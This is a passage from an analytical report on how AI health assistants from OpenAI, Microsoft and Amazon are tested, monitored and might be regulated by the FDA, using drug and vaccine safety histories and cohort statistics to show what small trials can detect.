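The other result comes from OpenAI's automated monitors, which check ChatGPT's conversations with the public for possible factual problems in health responses. OpenAI describes the monitoring as privacy-preserving. Over two months, the share of responses with at least one flagged problem fell by 71%.

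OpenAI says its health traffic amounts to billions of messages a week, far more than any premarket test could cover. It can see within weeks whether a new model is making fewer apparent mistakes, while a drug company would have to wait for doctors to send in reports. People who favour early release can fairly cite this as the kind of monitoring they have in mind.

But a 71% fall doesn't show how many bad answers remain, because OpenAI did not publish the starting rate. If the monitors had been flagging 10% of responses, they would now flag 2.9%, or 29 million in every billion. If they had been flagging 0.1%, they would now flag 290,000 in every billion.

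The flagged rate also depends on what the monitors can recognise. OpenAI did not say how often they miss a real error or flag a correct statement. If a new model makes more plausible mistakes, the monitors might catch fewer of them, and the flagged rate would fall even if the model were no more accurate. A reply can also be factual and still dangerous. Someone with a sudden severe headache might get an accurate explanation of migraine that doesn't mention they need to go to hospital, and a monitor that checks facts could pass it. Unless someone grades errors by severity, a wrong vitamin dose and a wrong insulin dose might each count as one flagged response.

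### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft's release of Copilot Health looks much like OpenAI's. *Introducing Copilot Health* (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026) announced a waitlist on 12 March for English-speaking adults in the United States and promised a "careful, phased rollout", with new AI features only after "rigorous clinical evaluations". Co-author Dominic King did not specify how many people would be admitted, Healthcare Brew (2026) reported.

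At the end of May, Microsoft opened a preview to American adults with personal Microsoft 365 subscriptions. By then, thousands of people had helped test the product, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Health*. That is enough people to reveal a common problem if someone was looking for it. Microsoft said it had done thorough safety testing but gave no results or pass marks. It also has a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how companies manage AI systems, but the certificate does not show how often the chatbot is wrong.

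Microsoft AI wrote in *Our values in operation* (2026) that the phased rollout "will let us learn from real users". That is a sensible aim, though it raises the question of what the company would have to learn before it stopped the rollout.

Amazon took longer and used more clinical supervision. According to Amazon, it gave a test version of its Health AI to selected members of One Medical, its primary care business, starting in early 2025. Other members got access in early 2026. On 10 March, Amazon began extending the assistant to its shopping website and app, according to *Amazon Expands Health AI to Its Retail App* (Ticong, 2026).

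Before launch, One Medical's clinical team tested the assistant on artificially generated conversations, including emergencies. Amazon said in March that the assistant had to "meet or exceed clinician-level performance on safety-critical decisions" before deployment. This requirement is closer to a phase gate than anything OpenAI or Microsoft announced, because it makes release depend on a safety standard. But Amazon did not explain how it measured the clinicians' performance or how far the assistant exceeded it. Artificial conversations may also be tidier than real ones.

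Other AI programs review the assistant's conversations in real time and can pass them to human clinicians. Users can also go from the chatbot to a One Medical clinician by message, by video or in person. Unlike most chatbot companies, Amazon could find out what was wrong with some of the people its assistant had advised, at least those who then saw one of its own clinicians. Comparing the assistant's advice with the clinician's diagnosis would reveal some errors that no monitor could find in the conversation alone.

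### Using the waitlist as a trial

All three companies used waitlists, which make a controlled trial unusually easy. A company could admit people in random order instead of the order they signed up. A month later, researchers could ask the people already admitted and those still waiting whether they had gone to an emergency department, stopped taking a medicine or put off seeing a doctor. With permission, they could check the answers against medical records, which many users of these products connect anyway.

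The people still waiting would go on using search engines and ordinary chatbots, so the trial would show whether the new feature improves on what people already do, which is the comparison that supporters of early release think matters. The trial would not detect very rare harms, but it would cost little and nobody would wait longer than they would have anyway. OpenAI had 28 weeks between its first users and its wide release, which is longer than Duke's randomised trial of Scout took. A company that objects to the delay caused by trials could therefore run one during a gradual rollout it had already planned.

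## The case for continuous re-testing

Trial results from ten years ago still apply to a drug on sale today because its molecule has stayed the same, but a health assistant can change from one month to the next. If a company tests the assistant only once, even in several phases, the results soon describe a version that is no longer available. Some researchers therefore want testing to continue for as long as the product changes, and the FDA is considering how that might work.

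OpenAI changed the model behind free ChatGPT Health accounts twice, in March and May, between the first release in January 2026 and the wide release in July. A free user who joined in January had used three models by the wide release, and whatever OpenAI learned about safety in the first weeks concerned a model that free users no longer had. Two changes in 28 weeks is a rate of nearly four a year. At that rate, the model would change several times during a phase 3 drug trial, which takes one to four years.

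Developers can also change an assistant without replacing its model, by editing the hidden instructions it receives, the documents it searches or the filters on its replies. When a company builds on someone else's model, the provider's updates can alter how the product behaves even if nobody has touched the product's own code, as Zhou (2026) points out in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*.

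A company could avoid the problem by freezing the version it tested, but users would miss any improvements made during the trial. If OpenAI had kept its January model for health questions until a trial finished, people would have been left with a model that physicians rated below GPT-5.5 Instant in the company's June comparison. Drug companies rarely face this choice, because an improved molecule is a new drug with its own trials.

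### Trials of a changing system

Researchers could instead run a trial that allows the model to change. In *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025) call the usual approach to medical AI linear, meaning that a team trains a model, evaluates it, freezes it and puts it into use. The team could update the model later, but there are few examples of this.

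Their alternative is "dynamic deployment", in which the model keeps changing while people use it. The trial covers the whole system: the model, its users, the interface and the rules for updating it. The team collects feedback such as 30-day hospital readmissions, expert reviews of sample replies, and user ratings. It then retrains or replaces the model, adds restrictions, or teaches users to ask better questions, and it keeps measuring.

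Re-testing should cover the whole system because a good model can still fail in use. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* gives the example of software for detecting diabetic eye disease, which was as accurate as specialists on stored images. In clinics in Thailand, poor lighting and slow internet caused it to reject images or time out. Re-testing the model on more stored images would not have revealed either problem.

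Rosenthal and colleagues argue that drug research offers a precedent for dynamic deployment. For more than 30 years, some phase 1 trials have used continual reassessment, in which researchers update a statistical model as results come in and use it to choose the next patients' dose. But those trials adjust only the dose, while dynamic deployment changes the treatment itself, so results from early users may not apply to later ones.

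Changing the model during a trial makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose a trial runs for six months with the same number of users each month, and at the end of the fifth month a new model replaces the old one and gives dangerous answers twice as often. Over the whole trial, the rate of dangerous answers would be only 17% higher than with the old model alone. Researchers could easily miss the problem unless they also analysed each version separately, and they would have only one month of data on the new one.

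A control group would still help. Researchers could compare people who have the changing assistant with people who don't, to see whether access to it does any good overall. The results would help decide whether the public should have such a product, but researchers would learn less about the version released last week.

An update could also hurt people before anyone has checked it. *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, a review of guidance and evidence from 2017 to 2025, raises this as an ethical problem with updating AI mid-trial. The review recommends a checklist for reporting changes to the model, its data and its test results. The checklist would help outsiders understand what changed but would not stop a bad update from reaching patients, which a phase gate before each update could do.

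The choice of feedback matters more when the model is trained on it. Doctors who rate an AI's draft notes can usually tell whether the notes are right. A worried user at home may give the best rating to the most reassuring answer, and a model trained on such ratings could become more reassuring with each round.

Rosenthal and colleagues accept that the risks of continual learning might outweigh the benefits in high-risk uses like surgical robots, or where no human checks what a system does. A health assistant has a human user, but that user often can't spot a mistake. For such a product, the continuous measurement they propose is more attractive than the continuous learning. Each change of model also gives OpenAI a natural point to stop and test.

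### Approving updates in advance

The FDA already has a way to approve changes before a company makes them. A company applying to sell a device can include a predetermined change control plan, which lists the updates it expects to make, how it will test each one, and the results each must achieve. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. After approval, the company can release a listed update without a new application if the update meets the plan's test requirements. Other significant changes go through the usual review.

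According to Covington, FDA accepted the first of these plans in 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorized it to do so. Each plan works like a checkpoint between trial phases that can be used more than once, except that the company runs the tests and decides whether it has passed.

The plans work best for narrow changes, such as retraining software on more images from the same kind of scanner. A new general-purpose model is harder to plan for, because nobody can list in advance everything it will do differently. A plan could instead set tests that any new model has to pass, but the plan's value would then depend almost entirely on how good those tests are.

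Repeating the same test also weakens it, as repeated looks at the data weaken a drug trial. Suppose a test wrongly passes a dangerous version 10% of the time, and the company keeps making small adjustments that don't fix the danger. If the attempts are independent, the company has a 41% chance of getting a pass within five attempts. A change control plan would therefore need to limit retries or use fresh test cases each time.

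Companies that use another firm's model have to find out that it has changed before they can test it. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the consultancy's 2024 suggestion to FDA to run a set of tests every night to catch unannounced changes. FDA is also considering a voluntary file in which model developers would confidentially give the agency details of their models, possibly including promises to notify customers of updates. FDA recognises that developers have little incentive to disclose this information.

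Another approach is to limit what a new model can affect. In December 2025 the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc that, according to Innolitics, uses a language model for the conversation and a fixed protocol for the medical rules. It is at least a partial exception to MedTech Dive's statement that no authorised device uses generative AI. With this design, a new model might misinterpret what a patient says, but it can't change the medical rules. But a fixed protocol covers only the problems its designers planned for, and people ask health assistants about anything.

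### FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is not draft or final guidance, and it does not change FDA's policy or tell companies what evidence to submit. It also leaves open whether FDA would need new legal powers to do what it describes. FDA's earlier work on AI devices began with a discussion paper in 2019, and the key guidance came years later, so Covington thinks formal policy on generative AI could take months to years.

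The FDA suggests judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The levels of independence, from lowest to highest, are giving information without recommending anything, directing the user to do something, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone.

Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy would rank low on this scale. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital would rank high, even though the software only provides information. Among products that act alone, one that prescribed antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would rank below one that ordered clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. A directive answer would still count as directive if it included "talk to your doctor."

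The FDA is considering whether products for patients are riskier than products for clinicians, because patients may be less able to judge an answer. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency also worries about long conversations, which can start with general information and gradually turn into instructions. The FDA counts both under-triage and sending people to hospital unnecessarily as safety problems.

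These axes are a sensible way to compare narrow products, but a health assistant's place on them changes with the question. One person may ask the same chatbot about poison ivy and then about chest pain. Most of its conversations are probably harmless, so if FDA judged it by the average one, the agency would ask for too little evidence about the dangerous ones. Covington also notes that FDA does not specify how much evidence each level of risk would require.

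For premarket testing, FDA proposes what it calls a competency-based approach, which borrows from the training and licensing of doctors. A company can't test a chatbot on every question people might type, just as examiners can't test a doctor on every patient the doctor might meet. So FDA would test general abilities first. It describes ten, in four groups.

| Group | Abilities |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies; staying within the product's purpose; admitting uncertainty |
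| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge; asking the right questions; calculating doses and other quantities; communicating clearly |
| Generalisability | Giving consistent answers when the wording changes; working equally well for different groups of people |
| Independent action | Planning tasks safely, noticing when a tool has failed and getting human approval before irreversible steps |

Some tests are harder than ordinary exam questions. In one, the patient's condition changes during the conversation, and the examiner measures how long the chatbot takes to recommend urgent care. A chatbot can also fail by refusing too many reasonable questions. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that companies would set the scope, scoring and pass marks beforehand and test the finished product as people will use it, since a good result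 for the underlying model alone would not be enough.

FDA calls this first part benchmarking. The second part, clinical confirmation, would check the product under more realistic conditions. From the least to the most rigorous, the options are:

1. running it on real questions from the past
2. shadow deployment
3. conversations with actors trained to play patients
4. having clinicians assess its work on real cases
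5. a prospective study, which might be a randomised trial

The FDA does not think every product would need a prospective study. For a health assistant, though, the first four options would leave an important gap. Tests with actors can show whether a chatbot asks about the right symptoms, but not whether a frightened person would follow its advice.

The pass mark is also unsettled. FDA suggests comparing answers with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with a "median clinician in practice". Those standards could give very different results, because a panel can discuss a hard case until its members agree, while a typical doctor may have ten minutes. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) makes the more basic criticism that companies normally derive pass marks from a specification of what their product should do, but FDA hasn't explained how to write one for a product whose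 answers vary and whose model keeps changing.

After release, companies could periodically repeat the benchmarks against the original pass marks, have independent clinicians read a sample of real conversations, and watch for falling performance. FDA asks whether other AI systems could do some of the supervision, and which changes a company could document without first getting FDA's authorisation.

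### Whether monitoring can replace premarket evidence

FDA's most consequential question is whether it should accept more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks before release if monitoring afterwards is strong.

FDA has offered this trade before, saying in earlier guidance on weighing the benefits and risks of devices that postmarket data might let it authorise a product while questions about effectiveness remained. Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, writes that in practice the agency has been reluctant to do so. She is drawing on experience with FDA, not a count of its decisions, but companies would still be unwise to assume that the agency will be more willing this time. The TEMPO pilot does make a version of the trade, but only for its participants.

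One possible reason for the reluctance is that removing a product from patients who depend on it is harder than keeping it off the market. This applies less to software, because a company can quickly restore an earlier version. But FDA would still need convincing evidence that the new version was causing harm.

More than 500 comments came in, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and Reuter reported that the commenters included patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

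Innolitics, which helps companies get medical AI through FDA review, strongly favours accepting less premarket study in exchange for more monitoring after launch. It argues that a premarket study examines one version of a product on one group of people, months before launch. It adds that small companies have to pay for the study before they earn anything, which could bankrupt some of them. Monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted, so Innolitics argues that FDA would end up with more evidence in total.

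The first of these points is a good reason to monitor, but it doesn't justify skipping the study. A test of the launch version can stop that version's common mistakes from reaching millions of people. The worry about bankruptcy is reasonable for a start-up but hardly applies to OpenAI, Microsoft or Amazon. The FDA would get more evidence only if companies did the monitoring and shared the results.

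Some industry groups have resisted monitoring requirements. When FDA asked earlier about monitoring AI devices, the trade group AdvaMed warned against "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements", MedTech Dive reported. AdvaMed preferred relying on existing quality rules and adjusting monitoring to each product's risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) similarly asks for evidence and postmarket controls that increase gradually with risk. Neither group opposes monitoring itself. But if FDA relaxed its premarket demands and then let companies decide how much to monitor, the public could end up with less evidence both before and after a product's release.

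The American Medical Association's *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine* calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports innovation. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups went further. They want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of their products, because the makers are best placed to evaluate them.

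FDA has asked how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others. In an earlier letter to the agency, the technology trade group CTA wrote that few established protocols existed for who should monitor generative AI in healthcare, or how. A hospital can check the tools its own staff use, but when someone uses a health assistant at home, the company is the only party that can see the conversation.

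Patients would bear the extra uncertainty. In a trial, they would sign a consent form and someone would check on them, but under the trade, they might provide the missing evidence without knowing it was missing.

The amount of uncertainty the FDA accepts before release should depend on how common the possible harm is. The FDA has little reason to accept uncertainty about common harms, which a small supervised trial can find cheaply. But no affordable premarket study could rule out a harm that affects one user in 100,000. The FDA would have to accept that uncertainty under either approach, and it can reasonably ask for strong monitoring in return.

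### Comparing a chatbot with a doctor in training

American doctors finish medical school, pass national exams and usually spend at least three years treating patients under supervision. They need a state licence to practise, most renew a specialist certificate periodically, and the public can look up disciplinary action against them. The FDA's approach borrows from each of these.

Re-examination works better for chatbots than for doctors. A company can run the same 10,000 cases through the old and new versions overnight and compare the answers one by one without endangering anyone, which no medical board could do with a doctor. The company has to keep the cases secret, though, because a model trained on the answers can pass without being any safer.

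Examiners may still learn less from a chatbot's exam results than from a doctor's. A doctor who can manage a complicated heart attack can almost certainly recognise a simple one, so examiners can infer a lot from a few cases. A chatbot may get the hard case right and then miss the easy one because the user described it in unusual words. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the term "competency" partly because it suggests a general, human-like ability. It would prefer that products be tested on particular tasks, with a statement of where they are unreliable. The objection is sound, but a health assistant that answers any question would need testing on a very long list of tasks.

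Supervised practice is the hardest part to copy. A senior doctor who doubts a trainee's diagnosis can examine the patient, but someone reviewing a chatbot's conversation usually has only what the user typed. If the user forgot to mention taking a blood thinner and the chatbot didn't ask, the reviewer can't find out.

A senior doctor also supervises only a few trainees, each with a manageable number of patients. A doctor seeing 5,000 patients a year would need 60,000 years to see as many people as ask ChatGPT about health in one week. Reviewing even 1% of a billion messages would mean reading ten million. Reviewers could concentrate on conversations that look dangerous, but another program would have to pick them out, and reviewers would never see the ones it missed.

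Doctors also have personal reasons to be careful, because they can lose their licence and their living, and patients can sue them. A model has no career to lose, and a company that had to withdraw one could replace it with the next. A chatbot licence would therefore have to put obligations on the company as well as the model, which is close to what the provider groups want.

A doctor is still the same person after training, but an AI health assistant's model can be replaced after approval. Letting a new model use the approval an old one earned is like letting a new graduate practise on a colleague's licence. Utah's pilots have something like a training period, because physicians approve the AI's first prescriptions. If every new model had to repeat such a period, ChatGPT Health's free version would have restarted it twice before its wide release. Benchmarks could help decide which updates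 need fresh supervision, but they would miss some problems, just as Duke's randomised trial did not detect Scout's mistakes with drug doses.

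## What small cohorts can and cannot detect

Phased testing, early release and continuous re-testing all rely on somebody noticing harm among people who have already used a health assistant. The number of users needed to detect a harm depends mainly on how common it is and whether it also happens to people who don't use the assistant.

### The chance of seeing a harm at all

Suppose a product harms each user with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n users in a cohort escape harm is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one case is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If a harm affects one user in 1,000, a cohort of 500 has about a 39% chance of including a case, because 0.999^500 is about 0.61.

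The table gives this chance for four cohort sizes and four rates of harm. Its last column shows the highest rate that is still plausible if nobody in the cohort is harmed.

| Cohort | Harm to 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Highest plausible rate after no cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 1 in 33 |
| 500 | 99% | 39% | 5% | 0.5% | 1 in 167 |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% | 26% | 3% | 1 in 1,000 |
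| 10,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 63% | 10% | 1 in 3,333 |

Phase 3 trials typically enroll at most about 3,000 people. A cohort of that size will probably include at least one case of a harm that affects one person in 1,000, but will probably miss a harm that affects one in 10,000. If an AI health assistant harms one user in 100,000, a trial with 10,000 users has only about a 10% chance of including even one case. If a company then released the product to 300 million people, it would harm about 3,000 of them. The company would need to test the product on 300,000 users to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case before release.

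The last column comes from the rule of three. If nobody in a cohort of n people is harmed, the 95% upper bound on the true rate of harm is about 3/n. This bound is the rate p at which a cohort would have only a 5% chance of seeing no harm, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The approximation is good for cohorts of more than 30. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications.

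The rule is a useful check on reassuring results. Duke's reviewers found nothing made up in 187 of Scout's claims, but Scout could still have been inventing as many as one claim in 62. If physicians reviewed Doctronic's first 1,250 patients and found no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as one patient in 417. If they found none in Nolla's first 100 patients, it could be as high as one in 33.

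These figures overstate what a cohort can detect, because the formula assumes that the cohort resembles the public and that someone notices every case. Suppose an assistant gives dangerous advice to 1% of users who take blood thinners, and a cohort of 3,000 includes only ten such users. The chance of seeing even one case is then about 10%. If reviewers also miss half the cases, the chance falls to about 5%.

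### Harms that also happen without the product

The rule of three applies only when no cases have been observed, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that the calculation is no longer as simple once there is one. A single case is weak evidence of how common a harm is. If one user in a cohort of 10,000 is harmed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. For a product with 300 million users, that range is equivalent to between 750 and more than 160,000 people harmed.

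A single case may not be the product's fault. People who don't use a chatbot also have heart attacks, miss doses and put off going to hospital. How often they do so is called the background rate, and only a rate above it is evidence against the product.

Suppose that during a trial one person in 1,000 gets to hospital dangerously late for reasons unrelated to the assistant, and the assistant's bad advice adds one more person in 10,000. A cohort of 10,000 would have about 11 late arrivals instead of ten. A count that averages ten will often come out anywhere between seven and 13, so nobody could tell from the count that anything was wrong.

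Researchers would need a control group, and both groups would have to be very large. If p₀ is the rate without the product and p₁ the rate with it, and both are small, the number needed in each group is about

7.85 × (p₀ + p₁) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

The 7.85 is for a test at the usual 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.001 and 0.0011, the trial would need about 1.65 million people in each group, or 3.3 million in all. About 1,650 people in the control group and 1,815 of the assistant's users would arrive late. The excess of 165 would be nearly three times the typical chance difference between two counts of that size, about 59. If nobody arrived late without the assistant, 16,000 users would give an 80% chance of seeing at least one case, so the background rate makes the trial about 200 times larger.

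Reading conversations can help because reviewers can see whether the assistant told someone with chest pain to stay at home. Drug trials have no comparable record of whether a pill caused a heart attack. But reviewers can't tell from a bad reply whether the user would otherwise have gone to hospital.

### How many drugs turn out to have new risks

Most drugs go on sale after trials in a few thousand people, so we should expect some harms to appear only later. In a 2017 JAMA study, Nicholas Downing and his colleagues checked how often this happens by following all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. They found that 32% of the drugs had a postmarket safety event during a median follow-up of 11.7 years (Brennan, 2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*).

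WTVR's *Nearly a third of FDA approved drugs had problems study finds* (2017) reported 123 postmarket safety events affecting 71 products: three withdrawals from the market, 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) and 59 FDA safety communications. The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years, according to HealthDay's *Postmarket safety events for 32 percent of novel therapeutics* (2017).

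Researchers often learn something important about a drug after it is approved, but the new information is rarely bad enough to remove the drug from the market. The totals don't show that all these harms were rare, or that spontaneous reports revealed them, since a new trial can also lead to a boxed warning. Nobody can count the harms that are still undiscovered, and Downing told Brennan that his analysis could not show whether the "right number" of safety events were being found.

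Newer counts mostly cover particular kinds of drugs. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers 52 cancer drugs that FDA approved early, on indirect evidence of benefit, from 2011 to 2020. FDA later took safety action on 36 of them (69%), after a median of 2.2 years. That percentage is more than twice Downing's, but Mooghali and colleagues also counted ordinary additions to the label's warnings. Only six drugs got a new boxed warning, and two left the market for safety reasons. *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents* found at least one new boxed warning for 14 of 37 drugs. For drugs that treat rare diseases, *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* found that label updates were frequent but few related to severe harms.

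Drugs that reach the market faster seem to need more safety corrections. *Regulatory challenges and current policy for cardiotoxicity detection in oncology drug development* describes a study of 382 drugs approved between 1997 and 2016. Those approved through faster routes averaged 0.94 safety changes to their labels per year, compared with 0.68 for the rest. Some of the gap may exist because the faster routes are for drugs that treat serious illnesses, and these drugs can be more toxic to begin with. The gap is still a reason to be cautious about releasing a health assistant on less evidence and learning the rest later.

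The number of harms found also depends on who is looking for them. FDA required safety analyses in the follow-up studies for 13 of the 52 drugs that Mooghali and colleagues examined. Of those 13 drugs, 12 later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. The analyses may have uncovered harms that would otherwise have stayed hidden, or FDA may have required them for drugs it was already worried about.

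### TGN1412 and the first six volunteers

Some harms are so common that almost any trial will find them. In the London trial of TGN1412, six men got the drug and two got a placebo. All six who got the drug had a severe inflammatory reaction within 90 minutes, followed by lung damage and kidney failure, but they all survived (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412*, 2006).

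Six cases out of six are strong evidence of harm, even in such a small cohort. If the drug harmed fewer than 60% of people at that dose, the chance of it harming all six would be less than 5%. The background rate was also effectively zero, since six healthy young men don't normally develop organ failure on the same day.

The trial detected the harm but injured more people than necessary. The infusions started ten minutes apart, so the eighth began 70 minutes after the first. Five of the six men got a severe headache, one of the earliest symptoms, 50 to 90 minutes after their infusions. The staff had therefore treated nearly everyone before they could have had a clear warning. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Northwick trial tragedy* (2007) reports that the official inquiry concluded the staff should have treated the volunteers one by one, with time for observation in between. A gap of two hours would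 probably have limited the injuries to one man.

A company that releases a health assistant to 1% of users and then 10% has the same problem. The pause between steps has to be long enough for harm to occur and for the company to hear about it. An hour is plenty of time to detect a software crash, but if the assistant dismisses a user's cancer symptoms, the user might not get a diagnosis for months.

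### Rofecoxib and heart attacks

The main danger of rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, was heart attack, which doctors see every day. An early warning came from VIGOR, a trial that compared the drug with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. A table in *NSAID Use Selectively Increases the Risk of Non-Fatal Myocardial Infarction* lists 18 non-fatal heart attacks among patients on rofecoxib and four among those on naproxen.

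But the trial had no placebo group. As *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* explains, the investigators suggested that naproxen might be protecting the heart, as aspirin does. If so, rofecoxib might have done no harm. Similarly, a trial that compared a new health assistant with an older chatbot could show which was safer, but not whether either was better than using neither.

The clearest evidence on rofecoxib's cardiovascular risk came from a trial, run while the drug was on sale, testing whether it prevented bowel polyps. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues reported the results in *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial*. Of 2,586 patients, 46 on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo had heart attacks, strokes or other events caused by blood clots. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patients per year, a relative risk of 1.92 (95% confidence interval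 1.19 to 3.11). Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

The difference is about one extra event a year for every 140 patients, which isn't rare. A cohort of 500 people taking rofecoxib for a year at those rates would have had seven or eight events instead of about four. Without a control group, the extra events would have looked like chance.

A trial's length mattered as well as its size. In the polyp trial, the two groups had similar event rates for the first 18 months, so a six-month trial of the same patients would probably have found no difference. But when researchers later pooled Merck's placebo-controlled trials, the results up to June 2001, more than three years before the drug was withdrawn, already showed a 35% higher rate of deaths and clotting events on rofecoxib, at the edge of statistical significance.

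If a health assistant makes people slightly more likely to delay care, the harm will resemble rofecoxib's more than TGN1412's. It could affect a lot of users and still go unnoticed because many people delay care anyway. Small cohorts and spontaneous reports are bad at detecting this kind of harm. A randomised waitlist would be much better, provided researchers followed enough people for long enough.

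### RotaShield and bowel obstruction

RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, went on sale in the United States in August 1998. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in small children. The vaccine turned out to cause intussusception, in which part of the bowel folds into the next part and blocks it. Between one in 2,000 and one in 3,000 children have this in their first year for other reasons, according to *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, a history by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

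Researchers had seen hints of this harm before release, though it is often cited as one that appeared only afterward. In 27 trials of several rotavirus vaccines, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants had intussusception, as did one of 4,633 who got a placebo. About two-thirds of the infants had received a vaccine, so if the vaccines had no effect, at least five of the six cases would have been in the vaccinated group about 39% of the time. The investigators could not conclude much from that difference. As a precaution, RotaShield's package insert listed intussusception as a possible side effect.

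Only about 7,000 infants received RotaShield itself before it was licensed. CDC later estimated that the vaccine caused one or two extra cases of intussusception per 10,000 infants. At those rates, the trials had a 50% to 75% chance of including at least one case that the vaccine caused.

By July 1999, the national system for reports of harm after vaccination had received 15 reports of intussusception in infants given the rotavirus vaccine. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* compares these reports with the background rate in New York, which was 51 hospital admissions for intussusception per 100,000 infants per year. Infants nationwide had received about 1.5 million doses, and counting one week after each dose gives about 29,000 years of infant life. At New York's rate, about 15 cases would have occurred in those weeks by chance.

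The number of reports was therefore no higher than normal, and someone who looked only at the total could have dismissed them. The CDC was worried because doctors don't report every case, so the true number might be much higher. The timing was also suspicious, since 12 of the 15 infants fell ill within a week of a dose.

CDC then turned to places where researchers could count both the cases and the vaccinated infants. At Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, the rate in the week after vaccination was 314 per 100,000 infants per year, compared with 45 among infants who had never had the vaccine. In Minnesota, the rate in the week after vaccination was 292. Each figure came from only a few cases, and the Californian difference was not statistically significant. But all three sources of data suggested a higher risk after vaccination, and CDC recommended postponing the vaccine until November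 while it gathered more data.

Two larger investigations found that the risk rose to 20 to 30 times its normal level in the two weeks after the first dose, and the manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October 1999. The spontaneous reports had given CDC a reason to investigate, but CDC needed a count of vaccinated infants and a comparison group to show that the vaccine was the cause.

### Testing for a known harm

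Merck was already testing its own rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, when RotaShield was linked to a rare harm. Merck then designed a trial to look for that harm. Heyse, Kuter and colleagues (2008), a team that included Merck researchers, explain the design in *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*.

Infants in the trial got their first dose at 6 to 12 weeks, when intussusception is uncommon, so that any extra cases would stand out. Half got the vaccine and half a placebo. Staff phoned or visited the parents 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose and completed the safety follow-up for more than 99.9% of the infants. A panel that did not know who had got the vaccine checked each possible case against a written definition. After each confirmed case, a separate monitoring board checked whether the count had crossed a preset stopping limit.

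Merck planned to enroll at least 60,000 infants but expected only about eight cases during the period of interest if the vaccine was harmless. To pass, the trial had to rule out a tenfold increase in risk with 95% confidence. With eight cases, that meant no more than four in the vaccine group. The results from the first 60,000 infants were inconclusive, so Merck enrolled about 10,000 more.

*Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006) reported that six infants in the vaccine group and five in the placebo group, out of about 34,000 in each, had intussusception within 42 days of a dose. In *Safety and Efficacy of an Attenuated Vaccine against Severe Rotavirus Gastroenteritis*, Ruiz-Palacios, Pérez-Schael and colleagues reported on a trial of a rival vaccine, Rotarix, which followed 63,225 infants and also found no greater risk than with placebo.

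Heyse and colleagues also simulated how their trial design would have performed with RotaShield. The trial would have hit a stopping limit at least 85% of the time, compared with 6% for a harmless vaccine. RotaShield's harm was therefore detectable before release, but the earlier trials were too small and weren't designed to find it.

Even a trial of this size can miss a rare harm. The estimated relative risk for RotaTeq was 1.6, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.4 to 6.4, so the trial could not rule out an increased risk. After release, researchers linked the vaccine to about 15 extra cases per million infants, according to Live Science's *Rotavirus Vaccine Linked to Serious Intestinal Disorder in Infants*. At that rate, which is roughly a tenth of RotaShield's, the vaccine would have caused about half a case in the whole trial.

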